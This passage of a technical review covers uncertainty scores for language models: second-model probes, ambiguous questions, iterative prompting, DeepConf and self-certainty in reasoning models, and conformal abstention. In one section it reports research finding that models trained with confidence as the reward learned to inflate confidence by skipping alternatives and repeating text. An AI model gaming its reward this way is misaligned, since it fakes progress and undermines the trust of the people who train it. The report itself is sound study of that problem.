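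A second model may not make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each question and answer through a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from the original model's probe. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different datasets.

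Much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. The table shows AUROCs for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, where that model's own probe reached 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weighting gave no weight to the original model's probe. The small models helped a little even though their probes were worse than the original model's, so a probe on a different model can add useful information. But the largest gains required a much larger model, which is not an option when checking the most capable model available.

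*Uncovering Confident Failures* instead compares the answers of several models of similar size and adds their disagreement to the uncertainty score. This does not require a larger model, but it fails when all the models have learned the same misconception. Retrieved documents can reveal even an error that all the models share, if the documents are accurate and cover the claim. A system can compare the answer with the documents directly, as the web-search checks in Chakrabarti's study did, or add the documents to the prompt and check whether the model's answer changes.

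### Questions with several right answers

If a user asks a model to name one princess in the film *Frozen*, and it answers "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" half the time, the semantic entropy is 0.69. The entropy is the same when a model asked for the target of Sotorasib is split evenly between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D. Both answers about the film are correct, but only KRAS G12C is correct for the drug. A threshold that flags the drug question will also flag the film question.

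AmbigQA, a paper that built a set of ambiguous questions based on real Google searches, found that more than half of the searches were ambiguous. One question in the set is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are valid answers, depending on what the user means. Asking the user to clarify would settle that question, but not the one about *Frozen*.

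Tomov and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on 2,553 questions from AmbigQA and 468 from MAQA, a set of questions with several answers. To estimate how a fully informed model would divide its probability among the answers, they counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with keywords from the question, and used an entailment model to check the matches. For one question, the answer Elsa had 188 matches and Anna had 91, giving shares of 0.67 and 0.33.

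If $p^*$ is this reference distribution and $p$ is the model's distribution over meanings, the two kinds of uncertainty add up to the model's expected loss:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}}$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only if the model matches the reference exactly. The table shows how well each score ranked questions by knowledge uncertainty, on the same scale as AUROC. The figures are averages over six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except in the last row, which averages two ensembles of three different models.

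| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hidden-state probe (small neural network) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

All the scores were much worse on the ambiguous sets, and many ranked the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order. When the reference distribution is spread out, a model that also spreads its probability is much closer to it than a confident model is.

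When a question has only one right answer, a spread-out distribution guarantees that the model is missing knowledge, because if no answer has a probability above 0.5, neither does the right one. This guarantee does not hold when several answers can be right.

Tomov and colleagues prove that for any model distribution over $K$ answers, the knowledge uncertainty could be zero or could be at least $\log K$, depending on the reference distribution. It is zero if the reference matches the model exactly. It is at least $\log K$ if the reference puts all its probability on the answer to which the model gives the lowest probability, since that probability is at most $1/K$. With Elsa and Anna at 0.5 each, the knowledge uncertainty is zero if both are equally good answers and 0.69 if only one is right.

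Comparing models does not remove the difficulty. If one model always answers "Elsa" and another always answers "Anna", the mutual information between model and answer is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two models, even though their average prediction matches a reference that gives each princess a probability of 0.5.

The test can assign high knowledge uncertainty to a model that is never wrong. One MAQA question asks for a component of the fire triangle, and the reference shares are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that answers "oxygen" with probability 0.98 and gives the others 0.01 each has a knowledge uncertainty of 2.18. A score with a low value in the table may therefore still be able to find wrong answers.

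*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) used a more common standard, counting a reply as correct if it matched any valid answer. It also found that uncertainty scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high. Ambiguity therefore does make wrong answers harder to detect, even if Tomov and colleagues' figures exaggerate the effect.

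The drop in AUROC also depends on the type of question. *MAQA* (2024) reports a smaller drop on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions that truly have several answers. It attributes the difference to the fact that most ambiguous questions still ask for a single answer, so a model may settle on one reading.

### Feeding earlier answers back

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). Their method, iterative prompting, tests whether the model changes its mind when it sees an answer it gave earlier. With two answers per question, it works as follows:

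1. Sample an answer $y_1$ to the question.
2. Put the question and $y_1$ in a new prompt, ask the question again, and sample $y_2$.
3. Estimate the joint distribution $Q(y_1, y_2)$ and the separate distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ of the first and second answers.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the answers:

$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2)\,\log\frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q_1(y_1)\,Q_2(y_2)}$$

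Suppose a model knows both princesses and still answers "Elsa" or "Anna" with equal probability after seeing either name. The first answer then has no effect on the second, so their mutual information is zero. A model that is guessing about Sotorasib may instead tend to repeat whichever target it has just seen. If it does so with probability 0.9, the mutual information is 0.37. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases, so only the new score distinguishes them.

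The method comes with a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. It assumes that seeing one answer should not change which answers are valid, so two answers drawn from the true distribution $P$ are independent. The KL divergence between the model's pair of answers and a true pair then splits into three parts:

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P \times P) = I + \text{KL}(Q_1 \,\|\, P) + \text{KL}(Q_2 \,\|\, P) \ge I$$

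The last two terms cannot be negative, so the total is at least $I$, whatever the true answers are. High mutual information therefore proves that the model's pairs of answers differ from the true ones. But a model that gives the same false answer every time has a mutual information of zero, so low mutual information does not prove that the answers are correct, and iterative prompting cannot detect self-consistent errors.

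The method avoids Tomov and colleagues' impossibility result because it also uses the model's response to a changed prompt. But it depends on a knowledgeable model ignoring the earlier answer. If the prompt already contains "Anna", the model might treat the repeated question as a request for another name and answer "Elsa". If it always switches, the mutual information is 0.69, higher than for the model that was guessing about Sotorasib. The bound still holds, but the distance it measures comes from the model's interpretation of the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. Tomov and colleagues make a related objection, citing studies in which misleading text in the prompt swayed models' answers.

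In their tests, iterative prompting scored 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.61 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on MAQA, almost the same as semantic entropy. The reference distribution may have lowered its scores, since a model that reliably gives one of several valid answers has low mutual information but high knowledge uncertainty when measured against that distribution. Even so, a method designed for ambiguous questions should have outperformed semantic entropy on them. Iterative prompting answers the theoretical objection, but these results give little reason to prefer it in practice.

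Another approach is to predict separately whether a question is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the uncertainty scores are almost useless for this. On AmbigQA with Llama 3.1 8B, six scores, including the one from iterative prompting, identified ambiguous questions with AUROCs of only 0.54 or 0.55. A classifier that used a hidden state from a middle layer reached 0.73, but only 0.56 on TriviaQA.

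They then trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and used the ambiguity labels or predictions to weight the two. Adding information about ambiguity improved error detection on all three datasets they tested, and raised the prediction–rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some scores. It helped even on TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as unambiguous although about 16% of its questions are ambiguous.

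## Uncertainty scores in reasoning models, 2025 to 2026

Researchers developed most of the scores described so far on models that answer directly. A reasoning model writes a long chain of working first. Althoubi found that Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with an optional reasoning mode, generated an average of about 5,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. It averaged about 16,000 on AIME, a harder competition for American school students. The working makes the model much more accurate but changes what the token probabilities measure.

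### What a long chain changes

A reasoning model generates its final answer from text that already includes its working. If the working ends with "so the total is 42", the model will put nearly all the probability on 42, whether or not the working is sound. The answer's probability therefore mainly shows that the answer agrees with the working. Uncertainty about the problem is more likely to appear earlier, where the model chose an approach or did a calculation.

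A score for the whole text includes those steps, but the dilution that affects perplexity is much worse in a long chain. In a chain of 5,000 tokens, one doubtful step with a probability of 0.05 raises the mean negative log-probability by only 0.0006. Most other tokens are routine, such as copied numbers and the ends of words.

Some uncertain positions are forks, where the chain could continue in very different ways. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied these forks by restarting chains partway through. For each of two Qwen3 base models, they took 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems, with two right and two wrong responses to each. In each response, they found one 32-token stretch with high average entropy and one with low, and generated 64 new continuations from just before each stretch. The table shows the share of continuations that reached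 the right answer.

| Model and original result | Restart before a low-entropy stretch | Restart before a high-entropy stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, right | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B, wrong | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, right | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B, wrong | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Restarting an incorrect reasoning chain at a confident stretch nearly always led to another wrong answer, while restarting it at an uncertain stretch sometimes led to a correct one. Correct chains restarted at an uncertain stretch often failed. High entropy at a fork is therefore a better signal of whether the result would recur than of whether the chain is correct. The experiment was small and used base models, which write shorter chains than reasoning models.

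### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score for choosing among several solutions to the same problem. For a solution of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, it is

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{L\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,P_t(v)\big)$$

At each position, self-certainty is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's distribution. It is zero if every token is equally likely, and higher values mean the model is more certain.

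Every token in the vocabulary has the same weight in the inner sum, so the score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. It can therefore rank positions differently from entropy. Suppose that in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token has probability 0.99 at the first position and the others share 0.01 equally. At the second position, two tokens have almost 0.5 each and the others share a total of one millionth equally. Entropy is 0.17 at the first position and 0.69 at the second, which indicates that the model is less certain at the second. Self-certainty is 4.6 at the first and 13.8 at the second, which indicates the opposite.

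When Llama 3.1 8B wrote 32 or 64 solutions per problem, selecting among them by self-certainty gave better results than selecting by perplexity or entropy. Perplexity tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself, which made each next word easy to predict.

With 64 solutions to each MATH problem, picking the most self-certain solution got 56.7% of problems right, still worse than the 63.4% from majority voting, in which the most common final answer wins. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They ranked the $N$ solutions by self-certainty and gave the one at rank $r$ a vote of $(N - r + 1)^p$. Suppose five solutions, from most to least certain, answer A, A, B, B and B. With $p = 0$ this is ordinary voting, and B wins by 3 to 2. With $p = 1$ the votes are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and A wins by 9 to 6.

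The combined method reached 64.1% on MATH, 0.7 points higher than voting. For a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on medium-difficulty MATH problems rose from 87.6% to 88.1% in a single run. The best $p$ changed with the number of solutions. These figures use the value that did best on the test problems, so they may overstate the gain slightly.

### DeepConf

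Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried to avoid dilution by scoring parts of a chain separately. Their method, DeepConf, starts from a confidence for each position, based on the $k$ most likely tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(v_j)$$

A higher negative log-probability usually means more uncertainty, but here a higher average means more confidence, because it includes the other top-$k$ candidates, whose probabilities are tiny when the model is sure of its first choice. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.001 give 3.84, while 0.50, 0.45 and 0.04 give 1.57.

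DeepConf averages $C_t$ over overlapping windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. A chain's score can be its lowest window, the average of its lowest tenth of windows, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence). The method then works as follows:

1. Generate many chains for the same problem and score each one.
2. Keep only the most confident 10%, or the most confident 90%.
3. Let the remaining chains vote on the answer, each with a weight equal to its confidence.

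The researchers generated 4,096 chains per problem, drew 512 of them at random, applied the method, and repeated this 64 times. The table compares the accuracy of majority voting over all 512 chains with the accuracy of DeepConf when it keeps the 10% with the highest tail confidence. The first four rows are mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. "DeepSeek 8B" is a version of Qwen3 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

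| Problems | DeepSeek 8B, voting | DeepSeek 8B, DeepConf | Qwen3 32B, voting | Qwen3 32B, DeepConf | GPT-OSS 120B, voting | GPT-OSS 120B, DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 89.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
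| GPQA-Diamond | 72.5 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 | – | – |

The average gain is 5.5 points for DeepSeek 8B but 0.4 for Qwen3 32B and 0.6 for GPT-OSS 120B. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so even the largest gain in the table, 14.3 points, amounts to about four problems. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the noise from the choice of chains, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses, such as GPT-OSS's on HMMT, to problems on which the model is confident and wrong.

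Nearly all of the benefit came from discarding chains. Weighting the votes of all 512 chains by their average confidence gave accuracy within 0.4 points of plain voting in every case.

DeepConf can also save computation by stopping a chain as soon as confidence in any window falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete chains. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS 120B used 85% fewer tokens this way than with 512-chain voting and got 97.9% right instead of 97.1%. Some of this saving comes from a separate rule that stops generating new chains once 95% of the weighted vote agrees, and plain voting could use a similar rule.

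*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also finds that it matters where uncertainty occurs. Average entropy fell during both right and wrong reasoning chains, but the two differed clearly in some parts. A profile of uncertainty along the whole chain strongly predicted correctness in mathematics and logic.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size, training data and design, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3 8B and 32B with their reasoning mode on and off, which does not change the weights. The study also included two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without a reasoning mode. Each of the eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times, which gave 74,944 samples.

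Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered. The collision index measures how far they are not, as the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the six wrong ones are 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 18. Then $C = (4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$, and voting picks 12. If the six wrong answers were all different, $C$ would be 0 and voting would pick the right answer.

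| Problems | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Only six of the ten 95% intervals exclude zero, so several of the individual rises could be due to chance, but a rise in all ten would be very unlikely if reasoning had no effect.

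An alternative explanation is that reasoning solves the easier problems, so the remaining errors come from harder ones that may have a particularly tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi compared only problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

More collisions should make voting less effective, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

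Agreement between samples predicted correctness slightly less well when reasoning was on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model.

The log-probability of the final answer changed more. Althoubi fitted a predictor of correctness to six signals, including this log-probability, output length and agreement among the eight answers. For the 8B model, the log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. The proposed explanation is that the reasoning chain commits the model to an answer before the model writes it, so a high probability reflects how firm that commitment is.

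In a joint fit, a negative weight on log-probability means that among answers with the same values on the other five signals, those with higher log-probability were more often wrong. Log-probability could still rank answers correctly when used alone, so the weights don't establish Althoubi's description of it as a signal that predicts correctness in one mode and error in the other. The weights also have no error bars, and at 32B the log-probability weight was negative in both modes.

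### Weighting votes and filtering them

Althoubi then tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases, so a small benefit is still possible.

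Althoubi and DeepConf tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Althoubi tested only weighting, which did almost nothing in the DeepConf study either. It had eight chains per problem, too few to keep only the top 10%.

Filtering chains by confidence can select the right answer even when weighting votes by confidence doesn't. Suppose 300 of 512 chains give a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 15, and 212 give the right one, with an average of 16. The wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4,500 to 3,392. For the right answer to win, its chains' average confidence would have to be over 40% higher than that of the wrong chains. But if filtering keeps only the 51 most confident chains, and 32 of those are right and 19 wrong, the right answer wins.

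*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) falls between the two studies, with 128 chains per problem. DeepConf-style scores barely changed the result of majority voting, except when the filter kept only 10% of the chains. Confidence can therefore improve on voting when there are hundreds of chains to discard, but the gains so far depend heavily on the model.

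### Length as a signal

A simpler signal is the length of the reasoning chain, since models tend to write more on hard problems. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, although their lengths overlapped substantially.

Researchers disagree about why trace length signals uncertainty. Devic and colleagues argue in *Trace length is a simple uncertainty signal in reasoning models* (2026) that training a model to reason creates the signal. According to Althoubi, they found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for trace length in reasoning models, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 in base models.

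Althoubi's results do not fit this explanation. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.87 for the four reasoning set-ups and 0.88 for the other four. The highest, 0.93, was for Gemma 3 27B, which Althoubi describes as having no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference between the studies to question type. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues had used multiple-choice and knowledge questions, where length varies less.

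This explanation is plausible, but only the two Gemma models provide a proper test of it, because Qwen3 has had reasoning training even when its reasoning mode is off. Althoubi also capped every chain at 32,768 tokens and marked any chain without an answer wrong, which makes length look like a somewhat better signal of correctness on the hardest problems. On AIME, 7.8% of Qwen3 8B's reasoning runs ended without an answer, which is more than a quarter of its errors. Most of these runs had probably reached the limit, so they had the maximum length and were marked wrong.

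Some other signals predict correctness only because they track the length of the reasoning chain. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's chains gave an AUROC of 0.81 on MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47.

Length transfers poorly to new kinds of questions. In all eight set-ups, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. On some tasks the relationship reverses. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found slightly better results with longer chains for most models. Claude Opus 4.5's average F1 score was 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its chains and 0.58 for the longest.

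### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right responses and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

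This training can make the model more confident in its wrong chains as well as its right ones. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with GRPO. After 240 steps, token probabilities in both right and wrong responses were concentrated near 1. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, tracked entropy at critical tokens, the 5% to 10% of tokens that were both uncertain and changed a lot by training. This entropy started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong chains, but fell faster and ended lower in the wrong ones. The model may have been getting different problems wrong late in training than early on, which could explain part of this gap.

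Confidence rises even in chains that the training penalises. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of GRPO that stops lowering a token's probability after it has fallen by a set fraction. But clipping also stops an increase after the same fraction, so it does not obviously favour confidence.

Yeo and colleagues show that penalties can sharpen a distribution too, which offers a better explanation. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picks the third in a response that turns out to be wrong. Lowering that token's probability raises the other two, and the likelier one gains more. One training step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.84. If the likeliest token also leads to a wrong answer, the model is now more confident in an error.

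Entropy sometimes falls only slightly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, a study of code generation, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for 100 steps. Its average negative log-probability per token fell from 1.05 to 0.92.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) measured entropy inside the model by converting the hidden states of intermediate layers into next-token distributions. Models trained with reinforcement learning remained uncertain until later layers than their base models did. Among solutions from a single base model, those where the model became certain at later layers were also more likely to be correct, but the AUROC was only about 0.6.

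### Confidence as a training reward

If confident answers are more often right, a model could be trained with its confidence as the reward, without checked answers. Earlier studies reported gains in mathematics from this idea. Jin and colleagues tested it on programming, where good test cases take a lot of work to write. They used four rewards, each averaged over the tokens of a response: self-certainty, negative token entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token, and the margin between the top two tokens.

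All four rewards helped at first, but the confidence-trained models later stopped improving or got worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model rewarded for low entropy reached 16.6% after 30 steps, while GRPO with real test cases had 15.4% at step 100. The model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The table shows the changes by step 100.

| | Near the start | GRPO with test cases | Confidence rewards |
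|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Negative log-probability per token | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

The models had learned to raise their confidence without solving more problems. Omitting the steps where a model considers alternatives raises the reward, because those steps have high entropy. Repeating text also raises it, because repeated text is easy to predict. The rewards are averages per token, so a response does not score higher just because it is short.

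Training on self-certainty also made confidence a less useful signal of correctness. It raised the scores of both right and wrong programs, and the two sets of scores overlapped more than they did after GRPO. Preference training produces similar overconfidence, but here it follows directly from the reward.

Stopping early prevents most of the damage but brings little benefit. Jin and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for 50 steps, then with GRPO for 40 more, and it reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from the start. Switching to GRPO at step 105 gave only 12.0%. Models trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% after switching at step 105.

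Rewarding confidence during training seems to work better when it supplements answer checking than when it replaces it. Chen and colleagues reward confidence at critical tokens only in correct responses, and penalise very low entropy at those tokens in incorrect ones. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, their method averaged 55.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO. The GRPO figures came from other papers, so the training conditions may not have matched.

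### When long chains make rewards alike

Another reward is $P(y^* \mid x, z)$, the probability the model gives to the reference answer $y^*$ after writing a reasoning chain $z$ for a question $x$. This reward suits questions whose answers a program cannot easily check.

Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, found that this reward becomes less informative as chains get longer. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, longer chains had more similar rewards whether their final answers were right or wrong, and rewards varied less between chains on the same question. They call this posterior concentration.

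Nearly equal rewards are a particular problem for GRPO because it divides by their standard deviation, so a meaningless difference affects training as much as a real one. For example, rewards of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 produce advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

Kao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation:

1. The log-probability of the answer given the chain equals the log-probability of the chain and answer together, minus that of the chain alone.
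2. For long texts that a model writes itself, the negative log-probability per token tends to be close to the average entropy per token, whichever text the model happened to write.
3. If this holds for both terms in step 1, their difference depends mainly on the length of the chain and hardly at all on its content.
4. If the average entropy per token eventually stops rising, chains of similar length will usually give the answer a similar probability.

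Step 3 is the weak point of the proof, because two log-probabilities can be very close per token and still differ by a lot in total. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens, while an answer with a probability of 0.05 has a negative log-probability of only 3 nats. The proof must therefore also assume that the part specific to each chain becomes negligible, and for chains of equal length this assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. The measurements are better evidence for the effect than the theory is.

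The study's results also concern the probability of the reference answer, which is unknown when a model is in use. A white-box score would use the probability of the model's own answer, and the study does not show how much discrimination that score loses as length increases.

To keep the reward informative, Kao and colleagues choose training questions that are less likely to produce nearly equal rewards, and penalise unnecessarily long reasoning chains when rewards are similar. Their method beat an earlier one based on the same kind of reward on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points.

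## Decisions based on the scores, 2022 to 2026

### Declining to answer

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The system withholds the 200 answers with the highest uncertainty scores, of which 120 are wrong. Of the other 800 answers, 620 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%. But the system has also withheld 80 right answers, and it still gives 180 wrong ones.

Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a person checks each withheld answer, at a cost of $2, and always finds the right one.

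| Cost of one error | Total cost, nothing withheld | Total cost, 200 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $300 | $580 |
| $10 | $3,000 | $2,200 |

Withholding the 200 answers saves money if an error costs more than $3.33. The next 200 most uncertain answers should contain fewer errors. If 60 of them are wrong, checking them too saves money only if an error costs more than $6.67.

Checking an answer generally pays off when the chance of an error times the cost of that error is greater than the cost of the check. If an error costs $10 and a check costs $2, it pays to check every answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the score is a calibrated probability, a developer can apply this rule directly, even when the cost of an error varies between questions. A score that only ranks answers can also work, but the developer needs labelled answers to find the score at which the chance of an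 error reaches 20%.

### Setting a threshold

Developers usually set a threshold by collecting questions with known answers, scoring the model's replies, and choosing the threshold that rejects the fewest replies while meeting a target error rate. The error rate on new questions may be higher because they chose the threshold to suit that sample. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore compares the target with an upper confidence limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. *COIN* (2025) also has a high probability of keeping the error rate among accepted answers within the target.

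In the example above, 180 of the 800 accepted answers were wrong, or 22.5%. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 25%. If the sample had only 80 accepted answers and 18 errors, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper limit would be about 32%. A developer with a small sample must therefore reject more answers to meet the same target. Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that one meets the target by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried.

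*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the labelled sample becomes very large. All three methods work with any uncertainty score, even if it is not a calibrated probability. If the score ranks answers poorly, however, they can meet a strict target only by rejecting most answers.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use labelled examples to turn a score into a decision rule with a guaranteed average error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use one to decide when a model should decline to answer:

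1. Choose a limit $\alpha$ on the share of questions that may get a wrong answer.
2. Collect $n$ questions with known answers, and record the model's answer and a confidence score for each.
3. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, count the wrong answers $k(\lambda)$ whose confidence is at least $\lambda$. These are the errors the system would still give.
4. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies

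$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

5. Answer a new question only if the confidence is at least that threshold.

With 1,000 questions and a limit of 20%, the threshold may let through at most 199 errors. The added 1 covers the case where the new question also produces an error. The guarantee requires the new question and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same source satisfy this. The new question is then no more likely to produce an error than any of the others, and the average chance of a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$.

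The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the opening example, the system answers 18% of all questions wrongly, but 22.5% of the answers it gives are wrong. A system that answers only 200 of 1,000 questions and gets half of them wrong still meets a 10% limit. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so some sets can produce a threshold that lets through more errors than the limit allows.

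Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested three confidence scores with Google's Gemini Pro on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. The match count is how many of ten sampled answers agree with the greedy answer. For the expected match count, the model counts the matches itself, and the score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the model's token probabilities. The third score is the log-probability of the greedy answer. The table shows the results with 3,200 calibration questions and a limit of 10%.

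| Score | Questions declined | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Match count | 11% | 6.5% |
| Expected match count | 12% | 8.2% |
| Log-probability | 22% | 8.4% |

All three scores met the limit, but using log-probability meant declining about twice as many questions. The answers varied in length, and a summed log-probability tends to be lower for long answers. On TriviaQA, where the answers were short, the three scores did about equally well. Log-probability needs only one answer per question instead of eleven.

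### Removing doubtful claims

Declining a whole answer because of one doubtful claim wastes the rest. In conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, the system removes individual claims instead:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, label each claim true or false, and give it a confidence score.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true.
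3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below it, and merge the rest into a text.

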